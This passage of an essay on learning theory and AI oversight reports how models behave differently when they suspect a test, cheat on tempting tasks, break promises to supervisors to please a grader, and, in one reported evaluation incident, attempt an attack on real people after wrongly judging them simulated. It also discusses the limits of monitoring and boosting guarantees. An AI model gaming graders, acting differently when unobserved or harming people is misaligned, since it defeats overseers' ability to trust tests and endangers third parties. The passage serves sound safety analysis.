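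The same bound limits how far a reviewer's 80% accuracy carries over. A reviewer who is wrong on 20% of changes is guaranteed to beat guessing only if B is below 2.5. The reviewer with the blind spot reaches that limit when encryption changes rise from 20% to 50% of the total.

The overseen system can also shift the mix of cases unintentionally. Suppose the coding model writes 16 versions of each change, and the company uses the one the student rates safest. Any given version can then be at most 16 times as common among the changes used as among those written, so B is 16. If 1% of the versions written are unsafe but get the student's highest rating, about 15% of the changes used will be such versions. The student is as accurate as before on what the model writes, but the selection concentrates its mistakes. Training the coding model to get high ratings from the student can shift the mix much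 more, and the company cannot know in advance what value of B would cover that shift.

### Cases that testing never included

If a case occurs in use but never in testing, P(x) is zero and no value of B satisfies the condition. The company can still split use into two parts. If a share u of use consists of cases absent from testing, and B holds for the rest, then

error in use ≤ B × error in testing + u.

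With a test error of 0.1%, a B of 2 and a u of 5%, the bound is 5.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the untested cases, and more tests on familiar changes would not reduce that part.

Harder tasks are one source of such cases. The company can score a test only if it knows the right answer, so it might test the student on changes that its specialists can check within a day. If it later has the coding model rewrite whole systems, which the specialists could not check in a year, the untested cases will be the ones on which its supervisors are least reliable. Success on easy cases is weak evidence about hard ones, as Burns and colleagues found with chess puzzles.

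A new, more capable model can have the same effect even if the tasks stay the same. It may solve familiar problems with techniques its predecessor never used, so the student has to judge a kind of code it was never tested on. The new model may also be able to cause harm that its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's clean record is no evidence of how the new model will behave.

The bound treats every untested case as a possible mistake, which is usually too pessimistic. Models often handle new cases that resemble familiar ones well. To turn that into a guarantee, the company would need an assumption about which cases resemble each other and how the student treats them, like the one behind the expansion theorems. That assumption would be hardest to check on the cases that nobody can judge.

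### Systems that recognize tests

Testing and use can involve the same tasks in the same proportions and still give different results, if the system can tell them apart. For a system whose behaviour depends only on the task and on whether it suspects a test, the difference is easy to calculate when the two suspicion rates do not depend on the task:

failure rate in use − failure rate in testing = (suspicion rate in testing − suspicion rate in use) × (failure rate when unsuspecting − failure rate when suspecting).

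Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of real cases, and it fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. It will fail about 0.3% of tests and 4.5% of real cases. The two failure rates would be equal if it suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if it failed equally often whether or not it suspected one.

Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), test recognition in Chinese models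 rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the 96% figure does not show how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. But a high rate can make clean test results much less informative. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 tests and behaved perfectly in all of those, only the other 120 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, 120 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 2.5%, whereas 3,000 would rule out rates above 0.1%.

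There is less evidence about how suspicion changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

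In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test even without the line, so the full effect of suspicion could be larger than 27 percentage points.

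A model can do more harm when it mistakes a real case for a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

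### Models that learn to please their grader

A model trained with a grader, an automatic process that scores its work, may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions, so ordinary test scores cannot distinguish the two.

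Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents such as articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

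| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, more often than the earlier version.

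The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed little. The researchers separately compared two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

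The trend in o3 was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and models that have had safety training may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, their results give reason to doubt that a wider range of training cases would solve the problem. A model that predicts its grader correctly gets full marks on every case the grader judges, so training does not correct it. Its behaviour differs from what the developers intend only where the grader is absent or mistaken, and a test scored by the same grader cannot reveal that difference. As in the argument about malicious noise, two rules fit all the data equally well, although here nobody has tampered with the examples.

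The company can remove some of the differences between testing and use by drawing its tests from real work. It could let the coding model finish every change, then pick 1% at random and have specialists check them before they take effect. The model cannot treat the checked changes differently, because the company picks them only after the model has finished the work. The rule of three then applies directly to the changes made during that period.

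However, such checks are slow. If the company checks 1% of changes, it has to make 300,000 before it has checked 3,000, and any failures among the other 297,000 will already have taken effect. The results also do not cover next year's harder tasks. And if the model has learned to produce work that satisfies specialists, the checks will miss the flaws that specialists overlook.

### Online boosting: a guarantee for any sequence

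Learning theory has a strong reply to the problem of changing distributions, which is to do without a distribution. Beygelzimer, Kale and Luo (2015), in *Optimal and Adaptive Algorithms for Online Boosting*, proved that boosting works even if an adversary chooses every case and takes the learner's earlier answers into account. Their main algorithm, Online BBM, is a version of Freund's boost-by-majority that runs N copies of a weak learner. Each round has four steps:

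1. The adversary chooses a code change and its true label, and shows the booster only the change.
2. Each copy of the weak learner gives a verdict, and the booster answers with the majority.
3. The booster learns the true label.
4. The booster goes through the copies in order and decides at random whether to train each one on the labelled change. A copy is most likely to receive the change when its own vote has a good chance of deciding the majority, given how the earlier copies voted.

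The weak learner must have an edge on every sequence. Over any T rounds, it may make at most (1/2 − γ)T + S mistakes, where S is an allowance for mistakes it makes before it has learned anything. With high probability, the booster then makes at most

exp(−Nγ²/2) × T + an excess of order √N × (S + 1/γ)

mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the edge is 0.1 and S is 30, 922 copies bring the first term down to 1% of the rounds. The excess is on the order of 1,200 mistakes, so it takes more than 100,000 rounds to become a small addition.

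Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that no online booster can do substantially better with so little information about its weak learner. In their proof, the weak learner predicts at random for the first S/(4γ) rounds (75 in this example), which the allowance S permits, and has an edge only afterwards. The true labels are also random, so the booster can do no better than chance in those rounds. Online BBM must be given the edge in advance. Their second algorithm, AdaBoost.OL, doesn't need it, but its guarantee requires many more copies and rounds.

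The theorem covers harder tasks, new models and a system that reacts to earlier verdicts. It counts mistakes on the cases that actually occur, so there is no separate testing phase whose results might fail to carry over. The experiments in the same work are less demanding because they used random splits of 13 public datasets. On average, Online BBM's error rate was about 5% lower, in relative terms, than a single learner's.

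To get this guarantee, the company would need a correct label after every round. That is reasonable when the outcome will soon be known anyway, as when the student predicts whether a change will crash overnight. If nobody can judge a change, step 3 cannot take place. If the company uses its reviewer's verdicts instead, the theorem bounds only the student's disagreement with the reviewer, as with AdaBoost.

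An edge on every sequence is also harder to achieve than an edge on every distribution. Suppose each change has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a change is unsafe if its score is above an unknown cutoff. PAC learning this rule is easy because, after enough random examples, few new scores fall between the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score seen so far. But an adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of that gap and toss a coin for each label. Either label is consistent with some cutoff, so the learner is wrong half the time on average, however long it trains, and no weak online learner exists for this rule. If the score had only a million possible values, the adversary would run out of midpoints after about 20 rounds, and the allowance S could cover those mistakes.

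Even when both requirements hold, the guarantee limits only the number of mistakes. An error rate of 1% allows 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, and an adversary who chooses the cases may be able to place those mistakes where they do the most harm. The booster can learn from a mistake when it receives the correct label in step 3, but by then it has already given its answer. If the company has acted on that answer and the change has deleted its only copy of the customer records, the label comes too late to prevent the loss.
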